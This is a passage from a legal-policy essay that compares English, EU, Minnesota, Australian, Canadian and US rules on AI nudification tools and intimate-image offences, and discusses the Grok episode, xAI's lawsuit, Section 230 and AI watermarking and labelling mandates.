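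The wording gives such companies some protection, because they must remove only copies they know of, and a company that cannot read messages does not know what is in them. If somebody in the conversation reports the picture, the company receives it and can act against the sender's account. Reporting helps somewhat against a determined harasser, but very little when hundreds of people forward a video to their friends, as happened to Hunter on WhatsApp. A request under section 3 has to tell the company where the picture is, and Hunter was not in most of the chats.

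## Setting duties for those who build image generators

Removal duties work only after an image has appeared, so legislators have started to regulate the software that generates fake ones. These rules can't treat real and synthetic images alike, because a generator produces only synthetic ones. A ban on nudification tools doesn't help a woman whose former partner leaks a real photograph, even where leaking it is the same offence as posting a fake.

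Making it the same offence to share real and AI-generated intimate images affects what the makers of image generators should have to do. If posting a fake nude wrongs a woman as much as posting a real one, a government has as much reason to prevent the fake. But that reason alone doesn't justify requiring developers to prevent it. Governments don't generally hold camera manufacturers responsible for hidden filming, so a developer can fairly ask why software should be treated more strictly.

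### Cameras, editing programs and generators

The law already treats tools differently depending on their purpose. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some owners used to infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies could be liable if they promoted file-sharing software as a way to infringe. Federal law also bans making or selling devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting conversations. An app sold for undressing women in photographs is much more like a bugging device than a camera, so banning it would not require a new legal principle.

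Duties for the makers of general image models are harder to set. Like a camera, such a model has many lawful uses, but unlike a camera, it can produce a nude image of a woman who was never naked in front of it. Its maker chose the training pictures and can influence what the model will draw. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company also receives every request and can refuse it, whereas a camera manufacturer never learns what its customers photograph. These differences justify expecting more of the model's maker, although the company can no longer see or refuse a customer's requests once he runs a copy on his own computer.

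Neither kind of company can tell whether the person pictured has consented. When someone uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and asks the software to undress her, the developer can't tell whether she made the request herself. A developer that refuses every such request will turn away a few people who want nude pictures of themselves, which seems a minor drawback.

Editing programs are a closer comparison, because people can use them to make similar fake nudes by hand. The usual reason for not regulating their makers is that the user does most of the editing, which also limits how many fakes anyone can make. That reason applies only to the manual tools. Editing programs now include image generators, and a company that adds one has no better excuse than a company that sells only a generator.

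Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter sound that users can't easily turn off, a simple precaution against covert photographs. A similar duty for makers of image generators would depend on how much prevention they can reasonably provide.

### The Grok episode

The flood of sexualised images that Ding and colleagues described came after Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy in late December 2025 for X users to alter other people's pictures by asking Grok in a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in swimwear, and the Center did not establish who had consented, so the figure is not a count of crimes.

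On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation in replies so that only paying subscribers could use it. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

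Several of these authorities had to rely on laws written for services that spread pictures. Ofcom said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Offences aimed at individuals were also hard to apply to the company. England's offence of creating a fake requires an intention to create one, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires knowing publication. When software generates a picture automatically at a user's request, it is hard to show that anybody at the company intended or knew about it.

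British ministers brought the creation offence into force in February and went ahead with a ban on nudification tools, which they had announced in December. Victims meanwhile sued, and Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, mentions a class action over Grok and child sexual abuse material. In a court filing, lawyers at the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited a reserve of more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. They blamed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" image modes and said the risks of those modes were well known.

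### England's offence of supplying a generator

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 66I into the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and it has been in force since 29 June 2026. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused made or adapted a "thing", or supplied or offered to supply one;
2. the thing creates purported intimate images of a person, or facilitates their creation;
3. a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused did this for use as such a generator.

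The maximum sentence for a supplier is three years, compared with six months for a customer who uses the tool to create a picture. The gap is reasonable, since one supplier can equip thousands of customers. A "thing" is not limited to AI and includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which should cover the file of numerical weights that makes up a trained model. An ordinary photo editor is not covered, because no reasonable person would think its maker sells it for faking nudes.

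Under the reasonable-person test, prosecutors do not have to prove what a developer privately intended. Even if the developer calls the product an art tool, a jury can look at its name, its adverts and the example pictures on its home page. Offering to supply the tool is enough for an offence, even if nobody has used it.

The accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people using the tool to make such images of somebody without that person's consent. A tool for adult performers who want synthetic pictures of themselves could therefore be lawful if it checked reliably who was in the picture and whether they agreed. The word "all" makes the defence demanding, and a company that installed nine good filters but skipped an inexpensive tenth that its competitors used might lose. The word "reasonable" limits this demand, since a court can't require a precaution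 that would ruin the product for everybody else. The Act doesn't list approved steps, so developers will have to guess until a court decides a case or the authorities publish guidance.

If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. An internet service that only stores a user's file is not guilty if it didn't know the file was a generator and removes it promptly on finding out. The offence also applies to acts abroad by British nationals and companies. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign website offering its tool to customers in England is acting in England, but would still have to find the people who run it.

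The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has a separate offence for generators of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 the official text still marked it as not in force. It is broader than section 66I because it covers mere possession, and it has no defence of reasonable steps. A person who has such a generator has a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was, or that somebody sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence covers only generators "made or adapted" for creating these images, so a general model that users can manipulate into producing them doesn't obviously qualify.

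The images covered include indecent photographs of children as well as pseudo-photographs and some drawings. Read literally, the offence would therefore also cover a camera built into a changing-room fitting to film children. The heading refers to "image-generators", so a court might limit the offence to those. Still, Parliament has come close to a rule on tools that treats real and generated images alike, apparently by reusing a definition of the images that does the same.

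### The EU's new prohibitions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI uses the EU bans. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

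Further paragraphs narrow both bans. A provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, breaks them only if one of these is true:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

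The word "reproducible" should protect a company whose model produces one nude after hundreds of attempts and never does so again, but it won't protect one whose users are sharing a prompt that works every time. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so a developer that learns of such a prompt has to act on it.

Recital 12, part of the Regulation's preamble, gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and responding to reports. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article is stricter because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, so regulators will cite the article while developers cite the recital. European courts use recitals to interpret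 a law but not to override it. They can probably reconcile the two texts here, because no filter is perfect and the article requires only "reasonable" measures.

An app whose purpose is to make intimate images can stay on the market only if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Recital 12 allows for virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations. It also excludes from the ban cartoons, pictures of people who can't be identified, and edits that don't expose more of the body. A program that only brightens a real nude is therefore outside the ban, which avoids the problem that sharpened photographs pose for the American and Australian offences.

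The exclusions also leave out much of what happened on X, where many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis. The EU's ban does not apply to realistic pictures in which clothes still cover the intimate parts. English law might not cover them either, because it has an exception for what people ordinarily see in public. A regulator that wanted to stop the bikini pictures would have to use other powers, such as those over platforms.

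The ban applies to users only if they are "deployers" who use a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore covers a business that makes such pictures for clients, but leaves a man who nudifies a colleague at home to national criminal law. Under Recital 15, member states should not punish the same conduct twice.

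The Regulation defends the bans as justified limits on freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business. Recital 14 notes that they cover only realistic pictures of identifiable people, make an exception for consent, and require only reasonable safeguards from general systems. European courts weigh interests in the same way, so the bans seem fairly likely to survive a legal challenge.

The penalty is up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the bans, and that individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Draft guidelines on how the bans apply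 are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate duty to mark generated output began to apply to older systems on the day the bans took effect.

The ban on child abuse material has no exception for consent, but it allows a defence under national law for people who act with legal authority. Recital 13 mentions police work and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to fix it. Without that defence, a company could hardly check whether its safeguards worked. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that the ban covers synthetic images that did not start from a photograph of any child.

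### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on nudification technology in 2026 after hearing from women whose pictures had been nudified. In a court brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes one who had never taken or sent a nude picture. She had missed two months of work, used up her savings and gone into debt while recovering and helping to warn the other women. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

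The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that was not in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law also bans advertising such a service. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

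Unlike the English and European laws, Minnesota's has no exception for consent and no defence for a company that took precautions. A woman who wants a synthetic nude of herself can't lawfully get one from an app, and neither can a patient who uploads a clothed photograph to see the likely result of breast surgery. The main exemption is for software that requires "substantial application" of the user's own technological or artistic skill in controlling the output. This protects manual editing tools, but probably not an automatic feature inside the same program.

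xAI reads the law as imposing strict liability. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports its argument that a platform can be liable whatever it knew or intended, simply because a user managed to create a covered image. The consequences could be severe for a careful company. Suppose that in one year Minnesotans make 100,000 attempts to nudify pictures with a general model, and that its filters stop 99.9% of them. The remaining 100 pictures would expose the company to penalties of up to $50 million. The state could answer that a company doesn't "allow" something it tries hard to block. That is a natural reading of the word, and if a court adopted it the law would be much closer to England's.

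xAI also attacks the definition of an intimate part. The Act borrows it from Minnesota's law on sexual assault, where the term includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of a human being. Those words suit a crime of touching, but they work badly for pictures. According to News From The States, xAI's example is a generated image, which President Trump posted, of himself, the vice president and cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. On xAI's reading, the bare chests of the men would put the picture within the ban. A court could avoid that result by deciding that "breast" here means a woman's, but the breadth is a real weakness in a law that restricts expression.

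The ban also lacks the limits that helped state laws on real intimate images survive in court, such as requiring proof of fault and lack of consent. Minnesota would have to argue either that it is regulating a product, not speech, or that its test of realism makes the law narrow enough. The product argument fits an app that only makes the banned images, but it is weaker for a general image generator, because a company that fears $500,000 penalties may also block lawful pictures.

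No judge has yet ruled on these arguments. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law with a temporary order on 31 July or a preliminary injunction on 4 September. His main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI "does not dispute" the state's interest in curbing these images.

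In August, the US Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months. The order doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

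xAI says its own rules already forbid sexualised images of real people without consent. It told the appeals court that its image generator has "rigorous protections" and has begun suing users who, it alleges, evaded them. It also says it has suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to 244 arrests. These figures show that the company acts on some abuse. They don't show what share of attempts its filters stop, which is what a court applying the English or European test would need to know.

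### Section 230 and generated images

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects American platforms against state laws. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, and states may not impose liability that conflicts with this rule. The rule does not affect federal criminal law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, interviewed for MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), concluded that states can regulate people who make and spread deepfakes, but only the federal government can regulate the platforms.

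That conclusion fits a platform that hosts other people's posts, but it fits a generator badly because the company's software made the picture. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a nudified photograph, the unlawful part is the naked body, which the user did not supply.

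Someone who asks an image generator for a nude leaves almost every detail to the model. That weakens a developer's best reply, which is that the software is a neutral tool carrying out a user's instructions, like a word processor used to type a libel, because the typist chooses every word. At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and so falls outside Section 230's protection. His remark isn't binding, but it follows the statute's wording. AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's case, which suggests that the company isn't relying mainly on Section 230.

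Section 230 matters much more to the businesses around an image generator than to its maker. An app store that offers a nudification app, a website that hosts a modified model and a social network that carries the adverts all deal in material that someone else provided. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for Minnesota's House of Representatives, describes Section 230 as limiting the liability of search engines and social media platforms for third parties' content. Minnesota's Act states that it does not alter that section, so the state could probably penalise an app's maker but not a store that merely listed the app. X would have trouble arguing that pictures Grok posted in its threads were a third party's content if a court treated X and xAI as one business.

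### Three developers under three laws

The laws differ most on developers who don't intend their tools to make nudes. The table shows how each law applies to a company with a single-purpose nudification app, a company that runs a filtered general image model on its own servers, and a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The last row covers someone who modifies that open-weight model to produce nudes of real people and republishes it. The Minnesota column shows how that state's law would apply if the court lifted its hold.

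| Who | England, s. 66I | EU, Article 5 | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose app | Offence, unless it took all reasonable steps to ensure consent | Banned, unless it reliably collects consent | Banned even with consent |
| General model with filters | Probably no offence | Allowed if the safeguards are adequate | Perhaps liable for each picture that gets through |
| Original open-weight model | Depends on its purpose and the precautions before release | Depends how easily people can make it produce nudes | Arguable |
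| Modified model, republished | Offence | Banned | Probably banned |

The company behind the general model faces the least legal risk in England, because the prosecutor must first persuade a jury that the company supplied it for generating intimate images. That would be easier if the company advertised a sexually explicit mode, particularly one that accepted photographs of real people. If the jury were persuaded, the company would have to prove that it had taken precautions. An EU regulator can examine the safeguards without first establishing the model's purpose, so the EU's test is stricter for a company that markets its model innocently but filters it badly.

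The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse individual requests or repair copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to take nearly all its reasonable steps before release, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data and testing whether a small modification undoes the safeguards. Under Recital 12, which mentions open-source releases, a provider's corrective measures depend on how it released the system. The developer can also argue that weights alone are a model, not an AI "system", which under the AI Act needs further components such as an interface.

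How much work counts as a "significant technical modification" will decide many of these cases. The original developer has a good argument that nudes are not a foreseeable outcome of what it released if a user has to retrain the model to make them, but not if he can switch off a filter by deleting one line of code. Many cases will fall in between, and the answer may change as modification gets easier. Minnesota's exemption raises a related difficulty, because installing a model may take technical skill, but the Act refers to skill in shaping the output, and typing a request takes very little.

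The person who adapts a model to make nudes is liable under every law, because that is the whole purpose of the adaptation. They are also the hardest to find, since they may be anonymous or live in another country. They may also earn nothing from the model, in which case a fine based on turnover would have little effect.

### How easily people can get such tools

The number of modified models suggests that this last problem is large. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt searched two public repositories for image models that users had adapted to depict particular people. They found almost 35,000, downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these, 96% targeted women, including some with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The repositories' rules forbade much of this.

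The researchers worked from the models' descriptions and download counts, so they could not tell how many people used the models to make nudes, though many descriptions signalled that purpose. One person may also account for many downloads. The figures still weaken the idea that technical difficulty protects anyone, because one person modifies a model and thousands of others download it.

Websites offer an even easier route. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, are depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, or about one in six women members. The headline figure covers several degrees of exposure. Live manipulated images turned up for eight members, all women.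 For 22, a page with the member's biography or portrait linked directly to AI-generation tools. For 37, search results remained although the content behind them may have disappeared or never existed. (Some members fall into more than one group.)

For the 22, the site's operator may not have made any image. The page puts a named woman next to a tool, and the visitor uses it to make the image. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its ban to these gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models. They also recommend duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, because most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that the EU's strongest platform rules don't reach. English law could already cover some gateway sites if a court decided that linking to a tool amounts to offering to supply it, but that would stretch the law's wording.

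Duties on these intermediaries may lead a payment company that fears liability to drop lawful adult businesses along with the nudifiers. But the duties do work on companies that a regulator can't easily reach itself. In May 2025, more than a year before any of the three laws took effect, the repository that hosted most of the modified models banned depictions of real people. 404 Media reported that it did so because of pressure from payment processors.

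## Combining the rule with watermark and labelling mandates

Bans on nudification tools are meant to stop people from making fake nudes. Other laws, now in force in the European Union, California, China and India, instead require somebody to disclose that software made a realistic picture. These laws seem to conflict with the offences on intimate images, because an English prosecutor can ignore where a picture came from, while European law requires the company whose generator produced it to mark the file.

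Labelling mandates and intimate-image offences can coexist because they deal with different wrongs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the EU's disclosure rules aim to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud. That is close to the false-statement account of the wrong, applied to all kinds of content. The intimate-image offences mostly protect people's control over their own sexual display, which clearly labelling a picture as fake does not restore.

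Combining the two kinds of law causes problems. Some offences cover only convincing fakes, so someone who shares a labelled image can argue that the offence doesn't cover it. And once many generated images carry marks, people may assume that an unmarked image is real.

### How the marks work

A visible label is a caption, icon or stamp that any viewer can read without special software. It is the weakest evidence of an image's origin, because anyone can type "AI-generated" under a real photograph.

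Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, and works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record of which tool made or edited the picture, and when.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the company.
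4. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key, and compute the hash again to see whether it still fits the picture.

If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the company made this statement about this exact file. The statement could still be false, though a large company has little reason to lie about its own generator. The main weakness is that the record is not part of the picture. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that metadata can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file, as usually happens to intimate images.

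A generator adds an invisible watermark by making tiny changes to a picture's pixels in a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a detector with the key checks for that pattern. Suppose the detector checks 100 points, and at each one an unmarked picture fits the pattern by chance half the time. An unmarked picture will match at about 50 points. If the detector reports a watermark only when at least 75 points match, about one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures will trigger it, assuming the points are independent. A freshly marked picture might match at 90 points. If ordinary handling scrambles half of the points, the total falls to about 70, and the detector will usually report nothing.

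Real systems are more elaborate, but their makers have the same reason to set a high threshold: to avoid flagging genuine pictures. A detected watermark is therefore much stronger evidence than a missing one. Text watermarks work similarly. The model slightly favours words that a secret key selects, and the detector counts how often they appear (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

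A company can also keep a log or fingerprints of everything its generator produces and compare later pictures with these records. This works even if a picture has lost every mark, as long as it still looks much the same.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Somebody described the picture as generated | Whether that is true |
| Valid signed metadata | The named company's tool made or edited this exact file | How much the tool changed |
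| Detected watermark | A generator using that key made or processed the picture | Who requested it, and how much of it is real |
| Match in a company's log | Its tool made this picture or one very like it | Who shared it |

None of these findings shows that the body in the picture is invented. Under the European Commission's guidelines, using AI to sharpen a photograph or correct its colours doesn't require a mark, but using it to remove a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning does. If a man uses an AI editor to delete himself from a real nude photograph of his former partner, the result should carry a mark even though her body is real.

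### The mandates and their dates

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, a provider must mark its generator's output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), a deployer, meaning someone who uses AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the EU gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking. According to the European Commission's official answers page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to label content generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

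The labelling duty does not cover the typical offender. The guidelines give, as an example of exempt personal use, someone who generates deepfakes privately and posts them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from fake nudes would count as a professional and would have to label pictures that other laws forbid them to make. Under the guidelines, a realistic picture also may not be a deepfake if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic, which could exclude many of the pictures that Grok posted in reply to public requests.

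The provider's duty covers more of these cases, because it does not depend on who uses the generator or why. It applies to a developer who publishes a complete AI system under an open-source licence, but not to one who publishes only a component, such as a model. That probably exempts many of the nearly 35,000 adapted models that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found in public repositories.

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed it as adequate. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code generally requires several layers of marking, the two main ones being signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is enough. IPTC, which sets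 technical standards for news organisations, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that the final code makes fingerprinting and internal logging optional, whereas the first draft required them "where necessary". About 190 organisations had signed by the time the duties began, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Signing does not determine whether a company complies. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), which compares the Act, the guidelines and the code, notes that only the Act is binding.

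California's AI Transparency Act also started on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it from January. It covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must add a hidden disclosure that names the company and the system and includes the time of creation and a unique reference for the content. They must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance information they find in files. From 2028, new cameras and phones must offer a similar disclosure for the photographs they take, which makes California the only one of the four to plan marks for authentic images.

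China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. A generator must add visible labels to realistic content, and metadata that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check uploads and tell viewers one of three things:

- the content is generated, if the metadata shows it;
- the content may be generated, if only the uploader has declared it;
- the content is suspected of being generated, if the platform finds other signs.

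There is no notice for authentic content.

India's rules, dated 10 February 2026, took effect on 20 February. They amend the existing rules for online intermediaries by adding a category of "synthetically generated information", which Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026) describes as a response to deepfakes. Services that let people generate such material must label it and add provenance marks. The legal publisher Chambers reports that these services may not let anyone remove the label or the permanent metadata. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

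| | In force | Who adds hidden marks | Who adds visible labels | What platforms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older generators | Providers | Professional users, for deepfakes | The Commission encourages them to keep marks |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Large providers | Users who choose to | Show provenance information from 2027 |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Providers | Providers and platforms | Check uploads and notify viewers |
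| India | 20 February 2026 | Services that offer generation | The same services and large platforms | Large ones ask uploaders and check |

India combines mandatory labelling with very fast removal. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes a three-hour limit for removing flagged unlawful content. According to Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*, the limit is two hours for sexual and impersonation cases. If the woman who reported a fake nude at 10 a.m. on a Monday had done so in India, the platform would have had to remove it by noon that day, nearly two days before the American deadline.

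The Indian rules contain both a labelling duty and a removal duty but keep them separate. The labelling duty applies to synthetic content that is otherwise lawful, and a service that offers generation must take reasonable technical measures to block non-consensual intimate imagery. A label therefore does not make such a picture acceptable. The removal duty covers nudity and sexual acts, including "artificially morphed" pictures, so the victim doesn't have to establish whether hers is real. A platform could hardly investigate that in the two hours it has to act. The short deadline also gives platforms even more reason to remove lawful pictures than the American one does.

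### Whether a label excuses the sharer

Suppose a man generates a realistic nude picture of his former partner and posts it on a public website to humiliate her. He has stamped "AI-generated" in one corner, and he argues in his defence that nobody could have taken it for a photograph.

In Australia, an AI stamp on a fake intimate image hardly helps a man who posts it to humiliate a woman. The stamp shows only that the image was made with technology, and the federal offence makes that "irrelevant". He could still mention the stamp when arguing that a reasonable person would find the post acceptable, but his wish to humiliate her would count for much more. Writing "I made this with AI" could even hurt him, because it would be evidence that he created the picture himself, and creating it raises the maximum sentence.

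The English offence requires a picture that appears to be a photograph and that shows, or appears to show, a person in an intimate state. A defendant could argue that a picture stamped "AI-generated" does not appear to be a photograph. A court would probably reject this argument, because the stamp changes what viewers believe about the picture but not how it looks. A photorealist painting still looks like a photograph when the card beside it reads "oil on canvas". Parliament could have required that viewers be likely to mistake the picture for a photograph, but it chose a looser test.

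The man's defence is much stronger in the United States. A digital forgery must be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture of the person when a reasonable person views it "as a whole", and the whole arguably includes the stamp. But the prosecutor has two good answers. People can also stamp "AI-generated" on real photographs, so the stamp does not let a viewer tell a real image from a forgery. And if the stamp were a defence, anyone could avoid the Act by adding a few words that the next person would crop out.

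The defence can reply that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused, and that Hustler v. Falwell, the free speech decision about a spoof advertisement, supports leaving obvious fakes alone. It can also cite the DEFIANCE bill, under which a label makes no difference, as a sign that Congress thought this needed to be stated. But an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Act means. No court has decided the question, and Congress could settle it by adding the bill's sentence on labels to the criminal Act.

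Canada's test may be even more favourable to a defendant who clearly stamped the image as AI-generated. It requires a synthetic image to be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording" of the person, and the stamp could make that mistake less likely. The prosecutor could answer that people glance at pictures on their phones and share cropped copies, so mistakes remain likely.

The position of the notice also matters under the North American tests. This table gives the likely result for the same picture with the notice in different places.

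| Where the notice is | Australia | England | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hidden watermark only | Offence | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| In a caption beside the picture | Offence | Offence | Probably an offence | Probably an offence |
| Stamped on the picture | Offence | Probably an offence | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A hidden watermark by itself makes no legal difference anywhere, since a reasonable viewer can't see it. But some platforms detect hidden watermarks and display their own notice. Someone who posts the same file on two sites could therefore have a slightly better defence on the one that displays a notice, despite doing nothing different there. England and Australia avoid this odd result.

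A label can help an American prosecutor. If "knowingly" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act extends to the fact that the picture is a forgery, someone who forwards a picture labelled as AI-generated can hardly claim to have thought it real. But the label also casts doubt on whether the picture is a forgery at all, because the Act covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic picture. If the sender crops out the label before forwarding the picture, the prosecutor can prove both that the picture was a forgery and that the sender knew it.

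A man might also label a real photograph "AI-generated" to protect himself. The label is no defence in England or Australia, or under the American offence for authentic images, which has no test of realism. It may still make the case harder to prove, because the prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the woman expected privacy in a scene labelled as fabricated.

The European Commission's guidelines state that a label "should not influence the assessment" of whether content is illegal under other laws, and that a label does not make deepfakes such as non-consensual intimate images lawful. But the guidelines are not binding, and they leave the assessment to those other laws. A label could therefore still matter if a member state followed the recitals of the directive on violence against women and punished only fakes that falsely appear authentic. National parliaments could prevent this by stating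 in law that a label is no defence.

A label may still affect the offender's sentence. A judge could accept that an honest, prominent notice reduced the damage to the victim's reputation, though the Americans whom Kugler and Pace surveyed thought labelled sexual deepfakes were no less wrong than unlabelled ones.

### What a missing mark shows

A picture with no detected mark may come from a camera. It may also come from a generator that adds no marks, have lost its mark, or carry one that the available detector can't read. How often each happens determines how strongly the lack of a detected mark indicates that the picture is real.

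The best count of generators, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, dates from March 2025, well before the EU's duties began. It examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in four (8%). The share is probably higher now, since many large companies have signed the code. The count is a poor guide to nudification apps, because a business that already breaks the criminal law has no strong reason to obey a marking rule.

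Evidence on how well marks survive is thinner for pictures than for text. Nemecek and colleagues summarise published tests in which text watermarks mostly survived light editing but became much harder to detect after paraphrasing or translation. In their own test of Google's open-source method on two models, detection on computer code was close to chance, because code leaves the model few choices in which to hide a signal. These numbers do not carry over to images, but Nemecek and colleagues' main complaint probably does, at least where a company keeps its detector and settings to itself. Outsiders can test a published method but not the system a company actually runs, so they can't check its promises about robustness.

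Signed metadata has worked poorly in practice. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's generator Sora, which attaches such metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was generated, and only in the description. The test used just one video, but it covered the platforms where most people would encounter a fake.

In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 images of unknown origin are synthetic. If 38% of the synthetic images were marked when they were made and half of those marks survived, detectors would find marks on 133 images. Of the other 867, 567 would be synthetic, so learning that an image has no mark would lower the chance that it is synthetic only from 70% to 65%. If 90% of the synthetic images still had a readable mark, 70 of the 370 unmarked images would be synthetic, or 19%. A prosecutor who used the missing mark as proof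 of authenticity would still be wrong for about one in five unmarked images.

The true figure for intimate images is likely to be worse, because people who make them can choose generators that add no marks. Better marking elsewhere could even hurt their victims, because viewers who get used to seeing labels on generated pictures will more readily believe an unlabelled one. A woman who denies that a picture is real may then have to explain why it has no mark, but under a single offence covering both real and generated images, she doesn't have to address whether it is real.

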